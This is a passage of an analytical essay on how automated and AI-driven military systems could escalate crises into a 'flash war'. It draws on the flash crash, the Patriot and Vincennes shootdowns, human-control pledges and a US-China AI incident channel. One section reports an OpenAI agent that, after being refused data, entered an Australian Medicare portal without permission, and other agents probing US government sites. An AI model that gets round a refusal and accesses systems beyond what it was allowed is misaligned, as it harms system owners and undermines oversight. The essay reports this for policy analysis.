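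The pause in Chicago worked because the exchange could impose it on everyone at once, so nobody gave competitors an advantage by stopping. Some investors also had reasons to buy once they had time to look. The circuit breakers that stop trading across the whole market after a large fall did not trigger that day. Regulators later introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

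### From flash crash to flash war

A "flash war" would be a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. Defense One (2015) used the term for autonomous weapons reacting to one another, and compared them to the stock market flash crash and a price war on Amazon. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* adds that each system may choose the best immediate move for winning a battle, while together they cause a war that neither side wanted.

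The article overstates the precedent in places. It says the Dow Jones index fell over 9 per cent in five minutes, but according to the official account, more than 4 percentage points of the day's fall came before the sudden plunge. It also says regulators found that high-frequency programs were the main drivers, while the official summary puts more weight on how those programs interacted with the fund's sale. Still, the crash shows that programs can behave as designed and produce a result that nobody chose.

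The comparison is weakest on how such an episode ends. Traders on an exchange use one system, which its owner can stop. Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out that battlefields have no such circuit breakers. A and B would each have to pause their own forces, as the trading firms did, but a ship that switches off its defences may sink, which is a far greater risk than missing a profit. No referee could cancel the attacks afterwards either. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, market crashes affect only money. In the reaction model, cutting the factor to 0.8 after 30 minutes would return the number of drones to its starting point in another 25 minutes, but any deaths before then could not be reversed.

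The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes an international treaty that would require a circuit breaker in all military AI. The breaker would trip if a conflict grew too quickly, as measured by the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. Offensive operations would then pause or shrink, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

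An attacker could keep its operations just below the threshold, or seize what it wanted and benefit from the pause. The article acknowledges this danger and suggests a more sensitive measure and some room for proportionate defence. It also accepts that defenders might suffer tactical defeats to prevent a wider war. A government losing territory would find that hard to accept, and the other side might have disabled its own breaker. A pause would also require a shared measure of the fighting, which the two sides would probably dispute.

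### Why neither side can test the interaction

A's engineers can test their own drones thoroughly, but the danger comes from how the two sides' drones react to each other, and B keeps its software secret. Suppose A has set its factor at 0.9 and estimates that B's is between 0.7 and 1.3. Each pair of replies would then multiply the level by between 0.63 and 1.17, so A cannot tell whether the exchange would fade or grow. To ensure that it fades for any value in that range, A would have to set its factor below 0.77, which might encourage B to push harder.

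Watching B's patrols in peacetime would narrow the estimate, but armed forces have good reason to hide their wartime settings until they need them, and to change them once the enemy has adapted. The *Texas National Security Review*'s *Introduction* describes unprecedentedly rapid innovation in how emerging technologies are used in Ukraine, especially air and sea drones. It also notes that armed forces have an incentive to degrade the data a rival's AI relies on. So even if A's engineers had obtained B's current program, it might be out of date by the time a war began, and they might be testing it with cleaner data than either side would have in the fighting.

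The crash surprised trading firms even though their programs interacted every day under published rules and the high-frequency traders had behaved the same way all week. Two navies whose fully automatic modes interact for the first time in a crisis would have less information for predicting the result.

Rivals could test their automated systems together, but each would learn how to defeat the other's. They could more easily agree to limit how strongly the systems respond, though each would still have to trust that the other had applied the limits.

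### The pressure to strike first or delegate more

A government that expects its opponent to act fast may change its own behaviour before any machine acts. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable and escalation more likely.

Suppose country A's leaders value peace at 100, a war they start at 60 and a war country B starts at 40. If p is the chance that B will attack, waiting is worth 100 − 60p, so they would strike first only if they thought that chance was above two-thirds. Now suppose they come to believe that B's software could destroy much of their fleet before they could react, which lowers the value of a war B starts to 10. Waiting is then worth 100 − 90p, and they would strike first at any chance above 44 per cent. The threshold falls even if B's intentions have not changed and its software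 works less well than A's leaders believe.

A could instead let its own defences fire automatically. If this brought the value to A of a war started by B back up to 40, A's leaders could again hold off striking until they thought an attack was more than two-thirds likely. Delegation can therefore reduce the pressure to strike first, much as Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. But if the same automation lets A attack faster, B's leaders will make the same calculation and feel pressure to strike first.

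Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that this restraint might not last if a competitor was more willing to delegate. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster, and that fear of such a defeat could lead nuclear states to automate a first strike.

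### Reasons to expect leaders to slow down

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms in early warning and strike. It also says that there is too little evidence to assess AI's effect on nuclear stability empirically, which is a reason to be wary of confident predictions in either direction. Altmann and Sauer note that the danger of autonomous weapons attacking their own side, faster than anyone could stop them, also encourages militaries to keep people in the chain of decisions.

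If a computer orders reinforcements in one second but the ships need six hours to arrive, each move still takes about six hours, because automation speeds up only the decision. Governments usually need days to mobilise an army, organise a blockade or negotiate a withdrawal, and they can review the plan while forces are moving.

Delays of this kind have given people time to correct errors before. The *Introduction* recounts an example from Scott Sagan's *Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the alarm announcing that war had begun sounded by mistake. An officer recognised the error before the base launched its nuclear-armed interceptors.

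Software can give leaders more time to think if they use it for that purpose. Suppose a missile will arrive in 15 minutes and analysts need five to confirm the warning. If software can correctly confirm it in one, leaders have 14 minutes to decide instead of 10. The *Introduction* also notes that secure networks help leaders convey their intentions reliably to forces in the field, which matters if they want those forces to hold back.

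This argument is strongest when a government can safely wait, which in a nuclear crisis depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike forces. If the side that waits could lose its fleet, general caution may not be enough, because each government might want a slow crisis but still fear being the only one to move slowly.

### Missile defence, cyber operations and drone swarms

The best argument for delegation is missile defence, where people often have too little time to approve each shot. Altmann and Sauer describe these systems as repeating pre-programmed actions within tight limits, usually against uncrewed objects. An interceptor destroys a missile without striking the attacker, so in the reaction model the exchange stops there. The exceptions are mistakes, such as the destroyer's, and systems that automatically fire at the source of an attack. Altmann and Sauer say that such systems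 blur the line between defence and offence. Firing at the source also adds a move that the opponent may answer.

Defense One described the danger of a flash war as especially acute in cyber operations, where programs can attack and respond without waiting for ships or aircraft to move. Automated "hacking back" would trace an attack and strike its source. In 2015 this was not US policy, and Defense One called it technically feasible but extremely challenging. If the software traced the attack to the wrong country, it could bring a third government into the crisis.

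The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operation against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to the *Introduction*. These cases show that governments combine cyber operations with military force, but not what happens when two automated systems retaliate against each other. Such an exchange might last only minutes and do little damage, yet leave a cabinet facing a slower and more dangerous crisis, unsure whether the attacker had been trying to disable its country's nuclear command network.

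Drone swarms fall between the two. Altmann and Sauer report that in 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small drones making collective decisions. The later Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Once two swarms meet, they could fight faster than operators can follow. But drones run out of power and ammunition, and Lin-Greenberg's evidence suggests that governments can tolerate losing them. The risk is greater if a swarm can go on to attack crewed ships or airfields without new permission.

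The *Introduction* (2026) finds that the use of drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles in the war in Ukraine has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. This is evidence against the idea that fast weapons inevitably lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about how a crisis might become a war, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, and the *Introduction* does not claim that their weapons were reacting to each other automatically.

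ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent change is that modern AI is used in far more kinds of operation than earlier, more limited autonomous systems were. It cites reports that American forces used the language model Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. People still approve attacks planned with such tools, but the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law worries that commanders would have little real choice in a crisis that left them only minutes to decide. In its example, an AI system warns that Russian tanks are entering the Suwalki Gap, where Poland borders Lithuania, and proposes responses.

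Even then, commanders could order a response that can still be corrected. Moving troops towards the border takes time, and a government can call it off, as officials did with the boarding of the Chinese ship, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone once it has hit the tanks.

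## Accidents by machines, and whether the opponent believes them

Nobody could call back the destroyer's interceptor either. By morning, B's cabinet has to decide whether A's government ordered the shot, permitted it or never intended it. If it was ordered, someone in A's chain of command chose to kill B's airmen. If it was permitted, A's leaders knew the ship's settings might kill someone and accepted the risk. If it was neither, the deaths surprised A's government as much as B's.

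What B should expect next depends on whether the attack was ordered, allowed by the system's settings, or caused by a fault. A government that ordered one attack may order another. If the government only permitted the shot, the system could fire again the next time an aircraft comes as close, because the settings have not changed. A fault can also repeat until someone finds it. B therefore wants the system switched off in all three cases. Retaliation might deter a government that gave an order or took risks too lightly, but it can't deter a fault.

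### Why the claim is more often true and easier to fake

Automated weapons cause real accidents partly because they assess so many objects. When few of those objects are targets, even a tiny error rate can make accidents a large share of a weapon's engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, studied how the Patriot air-defence missile performed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriots shot down two of them, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in that time, so two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

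Machines also make it easier for a government to claim falsely that an attack was an accident. When an officer orders an attack, other people hear the order. A government that blames him may have to punish him, and he may then tell his own story. Nobody can cross-examine software, and outsiders will struggle to rule out a fault that appeared only once. However, software can record what the sensors detected, which setting was on and when each command arrived. An innocent government can offer those records, which are better evidence than an officer's memory, although a guilty one could alter them.

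Suppose that in a normal decade A attacks B deliberately once and by accident once. If automation raises the number of accidents to four, the chance that any one incident was deliberate falls from 50 to 20 per cent, and B should be more forgiving. But if A exploits this by staging three more attacks disguised as accidents, there are four of each, and the chance is back to 50 per cent. B then has less reason to believe A when an incident really was an accident.

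### What an accident claim is worth

B can judge A's explanation with the same belief-updating rule it applied to A's patrols. Suppose B starts at even odds that the shot was deliberate, and that every innocent state would call it an accident, but so would 80 per cent of guilty ones. Among 100 innocent and 100 guilty states, 180 would make the claim and 80 of those would be lying, so the probability B assigns to a deliberate attack falls only from 50 to 44 per cent.

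A could instead do something that few guilty states would do, such as opening the ship's logs or standing down similar systems across its fleet. If every innocent state would do this but only 20 per cent of guilty ones would, B's belief that A is guilty falls to 17 per cent. The last two rows of the table allow for innocent states that refuse to do this because the logs would reveal how to defeat their weapons.

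| What A does | Innocent states that would do it | Guilty states that would do it | B's belief that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it was an accident | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Opens its logs or stands systems down | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Opens its logs, when secrecy stops half of innocent states | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Keeps its logs closed, when secrecy stops half of innocent states | 50% | 80% | 62% |

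Secrecy makes opening the logs less convincing, but it also gives some benefit of the doubt to a state that refuses to open them, because a refusal would prove guilt only if every innocent state opened its logs.

The cabinet's initial estimate matters as much as the evidence. If it started out 90 per cent sure the attack was deliberate because B's analysis software ranked that explanation first, the strong evidence in the second row would lower its estimate only to 64 per cent. Standing systems down is also less convincing if the attacker has already got what it wanted and no longer needs them, and more convincing if A leaves its ships exposed while B's drones are still nearby.

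Genuine logs can clear A's leaders of ordering a shot but strengthen the suspicion that they permitted it. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A's leaders ordered the shot, a 40 per cent chance that they permitted it and a 20 per cent chance that it was unintended. If B learns from the logs that nobody gave an order, its estimate of the chance that A's leaders permitted the shot rises to 67 per cent. To dispel that suspicion too, A would have to show what its leaders knew when they approved the setting.

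### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

RAND suggests that past cases in which automated systems hit friendly or civilian targets may offer lessons about more advanced systems. The Patriot shootdowns are among the best documented. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, but the Tornado did not reply. The British board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification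 equipment had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had little information beyond what the system gave them, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

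The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery was working without direct links to headquarters, not that the missile launched itself. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised against "autonomous fire units" and also against putting Patriot on automatic. A foreign government that read only that an autonomous battery had fired could wrongly conclude that no person decided to fire.

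Eleven days after the Tornado incident, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, so involving several groups of people did not prevent the error. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

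The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. The Patriot crew decided to fire, but the system had misidentified the aircraft, and the crew's training and missing communications also pushed them towards firing.

UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that the allies blamed each other at first. They then ran parallel investigations and shared information openly. The British board examined the wreckage and the flight recorder, and had statements from American witnesses. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the shootdown had no single cause, and listed the Tornado's faulty equipment among the causes. US Central Command emphasized that equipment more,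 and concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

These findings came out almost 14 months after the shootdown, far too late to help a cabinet that has to decide overnight. Britain also had no reason to think its ally had attacked on purpose. The case is good evidence of how two governments can establish the cause of an accident together, but we can learn little from it about whether the same evidence would convince an enemy.

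### The Vincennes and Iran's response

The injured state was an adversary when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew believed that a fighter was diving towards them, and the captain ordered them to fire two missiles.

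American officials first said that the aircraft had been descending outside the commercial air corridor. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data recorded by Aegis to show that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor. The data supported the claim that the crew had made a mistake, but it also showed that the first official account was wrong. A government that rushes to explain an accident risks getting it wrong, because its early account may come from the same confused people who caused the accident.

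Iran called the shootdown a deliberate crime and took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal responsibility. Iran had good reason to doubt the American account because the United States had been fighting Iranian forces in the Gulf and was investigating itself. In the terms of the earlier example, Iran started out much closer to certain that the attack was deliberate than Britain did, and it received weaker evidence of an accident. Iran may also have had political reasons to keep calling the attack deliberate, whatever its leaders believed in private.

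### AI agents in government systems

In 2026 governments faced a new version of the problem when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, accessed systems without permission. In the best-documented case, an internal agent at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was assigned to research medical spending. After being refused certain data, it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

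| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running the portal kept for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the vulnerability existed |
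| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident |

The news took 83 days to reach the Australian government and about nine more to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach that month. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. It later apologised, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company would set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

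Australia's government does not appear to have suspected a deliberate attack. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review described the event as "mis-aligned activity" by a model, which is close to the company's own wording. One good reason to believe OpenAI was that it reported the breach before Australia had detected it. If 60 per cent of innocent intruders and 2 per cent of hostile ones would report themselves, a report would lower an initial 50 per cent chance of a deliberate attack to about 3 per cent. A cannot give B this kind of evidence, because B already knew its airmen were dead when the minister called.

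The delay still did damage, because the government could not protect a system it did not know had been breached. In October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests. As a result, he said, it had told the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

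American agencies had less serious cases. OpenAI disclosed that over the summer, agents had searched federal sites, including those of the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in ways nobody had asked for. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the SEC said the agents had not accessed non-public information, and the Education Department found no sign of an effect on its website or databases. OpenAI warned the agencies and paused training of its latest models.

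Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. A government facing such an attempt has to work out who owns the agent before it can ask what the owner intended. A hostile intelligence service could pass off its own intrusion as the work of a company's runaway agent, and the real incidents of 2026 make that story more plausible than it would have been a year earlier.

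### How the public assigns blame

Leaders also have to consider how their own public will judge harm by a machine. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) describes a University of Essex study, led by Rael Dawtry, in which people held a military robot more responsible for the same civilian deaths when it was described as more advanced. They would not necessarily blame its owners less, because people don't have a fixed amount of blame to divide between the robot and the general.

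In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three possible reasons for the public's opposition to autonomous weapons: that they might cause accidents, that nobody might be responsible for the harm, and that killing by machine is undignified. A summary from their research centre, Peace Research Center Prague, titled *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, reports that accidents mattered most. People who had opposed the weapons shifted towards favouring them after reading that they were less likely than human-operated ones to misidentify a target. Spelling out who in the chain of command was responsible had only a limited effect.

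A later survey experiment by the same researchers and Anja Dahlmann covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. If these attitudes carry over to a crisis, A's explanation that its software made a mistake might convince B's public both that the shot was unintended and that A should not be using such weapons at all.

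None of these experiments tested whether participants thought a state should retaliate for harm caused by another state's weapon. In an earlier study, *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf and colleagues asked Americans about approval, ethics and blame for civilian deaths. Those answers don't measure support for retaliation, because a person can blame A's government for recklessness and still prefer compensation to an air strike. Lin-Greenberg's games did measure retaliation, but for harm done to a machine. Researchers could test the question more directly by telling some participants that an officer had killed the four airmen and others that software had, varying whether A opened its logs, and asking each group how B should respond.

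### An excuse for restraint or for aggression

B's leaders could use the machine as a reason not to retaliate, telling voters that a malfunction is not an attack. British MPs may similarly have found it easier to justify backing down from an automated threat. A could apologise without having to defend or punish an officer. Australia's response partly fit this pattern. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The federal police opened no criminal investigation.

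But Australia did not accept the lack of intent as a full excuse. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had ordered the act. If states held one another to a similar standard, A would gain less from falsely claiming an accident, because it would still be responsible for failing to prevent the act. B's leaders would also find it harder to excuse A when they wanted to avoid a fight.

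The same excuse could tempt an attacker. Suppose A gains 10 from destroying a patrol boat and loses 40 if B retaliates. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 25 per cent. If B would normally retaliate half the time, A expects to lose 10. If blaming software lowers the chance to 20 per cent, A expects to gain 2.

A could not use this excuse forever, though the Patriot cases suggest it might work more than once. Two shootdowns in 11 days would look deliberate if two officers had chosen them independently, but a shared weakness in software or training can easily cause the same accident twice. B should become much more suspicious if A says it has fixed the fault and the accident happens again.

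When A blames a malfunction, it admits to its allies and its own pilots that its weapons are unreliable. The excuse also conflicts with using automation as a threat. A government that publicly puts its ships on automatic to show resolve wants its rival to believe it has accepted the risk of an unplanned shot. If such a shot kills someone, the rival can reasonably say that the government permitted it.

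No government in these cases is known to have disguised a deliberate attack as a machine's mistake, but a successful disguise would be recorded as an accident. The evidence for restraint is also limited, since Britain was dealing with an ally and Australia with a company, and neither had much reason to want a fight. It seems most likely that machines make small incidents easier to forgive and, for the same reason, more tempting to cause. This would fit Lin-Greenberg's expectation that drones bring more frequent but less intense confrontations. With four airmen dead, however, B's leaders may feel they have to respond even if they believe the minister.

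## Rules and channels meant to make automated decisions easier to read

If A and B had agreed on rules before the shooting, B's cabinet would not have to rely on the minister's word alone. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Under other proposals, rivals would disclose more about their military software or put some targets off limits.

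### Pledges about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had argued for commitments of this kind earlier that year. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls China's agreement "a valuable first step" and describes the progress since their earlier article as modest.

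| Who made the pledge | What people must control or take part in | Form |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | UN working paper |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nonbinding agreement |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025 | Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement of policy in US law |
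| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Major military operations of any kind, according to the US treasury secretary | Spoken account by one side |

The 2022 wording does not mention AI, but it is the only one of the nuclear pledges that covers the information behind a decision. Shanahan points out that the US State Department used almost the same words in a draft of its declaration on responsible military AI. The final version did not mention nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

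Russia has made no pledge comparable to Biden and Xi's. It could probably make the same one without changing Perimeter, which by most accounts leaves the final decision to an officer. The pledge would rule out only the fully automatic version that Soviet leaders considered.

These pledges are meant to reduce a rival's doubt about whether a machine could start a nuclear war by itself. Shanahan argues that even the perception that a state is considering less human oversight could be destabilising, so a pledge may help even if nobody was planning to automate. But a rival cannot inspect the launch system, so it has to judge the promise by indirect signs such as military exercises, budgets and what officers tell their parliaments.

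### Approving a decision and relying on a machine

A pledge of human approval, such as the Biden-Xi pledge, guarantees that a person reviews the decision but not that the reviewer will catch the machine's errors. Suppose two presidents each receive a warning of a nuclear attack and have ten minutes to respond. One asks a radar crew for a separate assessment and questions the analysts before ordering retaliation. The other reads a summary written by software and gives the same order. Both have kept the pledge, although software largely made the second decision.

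General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while authority stayed with people. These aims can be compatible, but the pledge does not specify how officers would use any time the software saves. Human control becomes stronger if they spend that time checking the software's output, and weaker if commanders use it to act sooner.

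Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This makes an automated launch seem more distant, but Shanahan expects AI used in planning and intelligence to influence nuclear decisions without leaders noticing. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp now mention work on using AI for the cybersecurity of those systems, so this may have begun to change, if only for a supporting task.

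Shanahan wants leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The same rule would have helped readers of the report on the Chinese ship. A president would learn more from the disclosures than a rival would, but the rival also benefits if the president knows when to be sceptical.

A government could measure its own reliance on machines by planting errors in exercises. If officers caught 16 of 20 errors, the best estimate of their success rate would be 80 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Publishing the result might reassure a rival that people check the machine, but the rival would also learn that about one deception in five gets through.

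### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, if the American account is accurate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

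The first rule would probably have stopped the destroyer's captain from switching the air defence to automatic, but the second would have allowed it, since shooting down one drone is not a major operation. The second rule might also allow software to choose every target in a month of bombing, as long as a person had approved the campaign at the start. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only the whole operation.

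The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). China's official news agency reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording could cover civilian AI as well as weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

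Neither side could show that the other had broken a rule this vague. A usable definition would need to specify the kind of action and the person's part in it, for example that an officer must approve each attack on a crewed ship or aircraft. Even common words need defining, as the British inquiry's use of "autonomous" for the Patriot battery showed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

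### The US-China incident channel

The channel deals with a different doubt, about whether something that has just happened was an attack. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set it up and to hold regular talks on AI. They could not agree on a name for the talks. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue".

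The first talks took place that month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handle trade between the two countries, lead the talks. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also gave mostly civilian examples of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought likely triggers would include an AI agent entering websites without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentioned an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson gave a military example, saying that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

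Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The destroyer's shot fits neither category, and neither does a defensive program that works as intended but looks like an attacker. Suppose B's software detects an intrusion into its power grid and automatically disables the server in A that the intrusion came through. That server also runs the cranes at one of A's naval ports, so A's software reports an attack on the port. If B sent a message giving the server's address and the time its program acted, A could compare both with its own records. The message would give A an innocent explanation that it could partly check, though it would not prove what B's leaders intended. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, gives an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in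 national security.

### When nobody sends a message

Once a channel exists, silence also becomes evidence. Suppose B thinks an incident is as likely to have been deliberate as not, and that 10 per cent of guilty governments would send a false explanation within an hour. The table shows how B's belief should change for different shares of innocent governments that would send a message in that time.

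| Innocent governments that would send a message within an hour | B's belief in a deliberate attack if a message arrives | B's belief if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 33% | 53% |

If B assumes that 70 per cent of innocent governments would report within an hour when only 20 per cent would, B will become far too suspicious after an hour of silence. The mistake is easy to make, because a government can report only what it knows. In the Medicare case, 54 days passed between the agent's entry and the date by which OpenAI's own security team had documented it. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for reporting them to each other.

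A low reporting threshold would capture more incidents but could make the important ones harder to find. If companies reported 500 unauthorised entries a year and five of them could be mistaken for attacks, 99 per cent of the reports would not matter to a crisis, and officials might stop reading them closely.

### What became of the November talks

The governments left these details for later. A Chinese commentary republished by 中财网, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), cites people involved in the negotiations as saying that time was short in September and that the next round would take up specific issues. It suggests agreeing on how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, and what should happen if a side fails to do so.

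On 10 November, Bessent said the US-China AI talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

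*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of US-China talks on AI. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have published a result. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that by early December the two countries were arguing again about chips and the treatment of American companies in China, although Trump and Xi were expected to meet in Miami that month.

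Such disputes make the channel more necessary but could also end it. Triolo thinks it could stay useful when tension is high, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine tests would help build that habit. If each side sent a test message at a random hour every week, both would soon know whether the other answered and how quickly. This makes a channel easier to check than any pledge about software, though the tests would not show whether its users would tell the truth.

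### Letting a rival see how the software behaves

Disclosure is meant to help a rival predict how a machine will behave before anything goes wrong. CSIS has suggested "open algorithms", meaning that rivals should know more about each other's military software. Its experiment weakly supports this, since players who knew more about Purple's AI chose milder moves more often. But most facts that would help B avoid an accident could also help it plan an attack.

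| What A discloses | What B no longer has to guess | How B could exploit it | How B could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions need a person's approval | Whether somebody chose such an act | Strike when officers have no time to approve a reply | From logs after an incident |
| Where and when systems are on automatic | Whether settings could explain a shot | Probe at other times and places | Hardly at all, since the ships look the same |
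| How close a craft may come | Which approaches are safe | Stay just outside the limit | By watching many encounters |
| The code | How the system responds to almost any input | Search for inputs that fool it | By testing it, if A really runs the same code |

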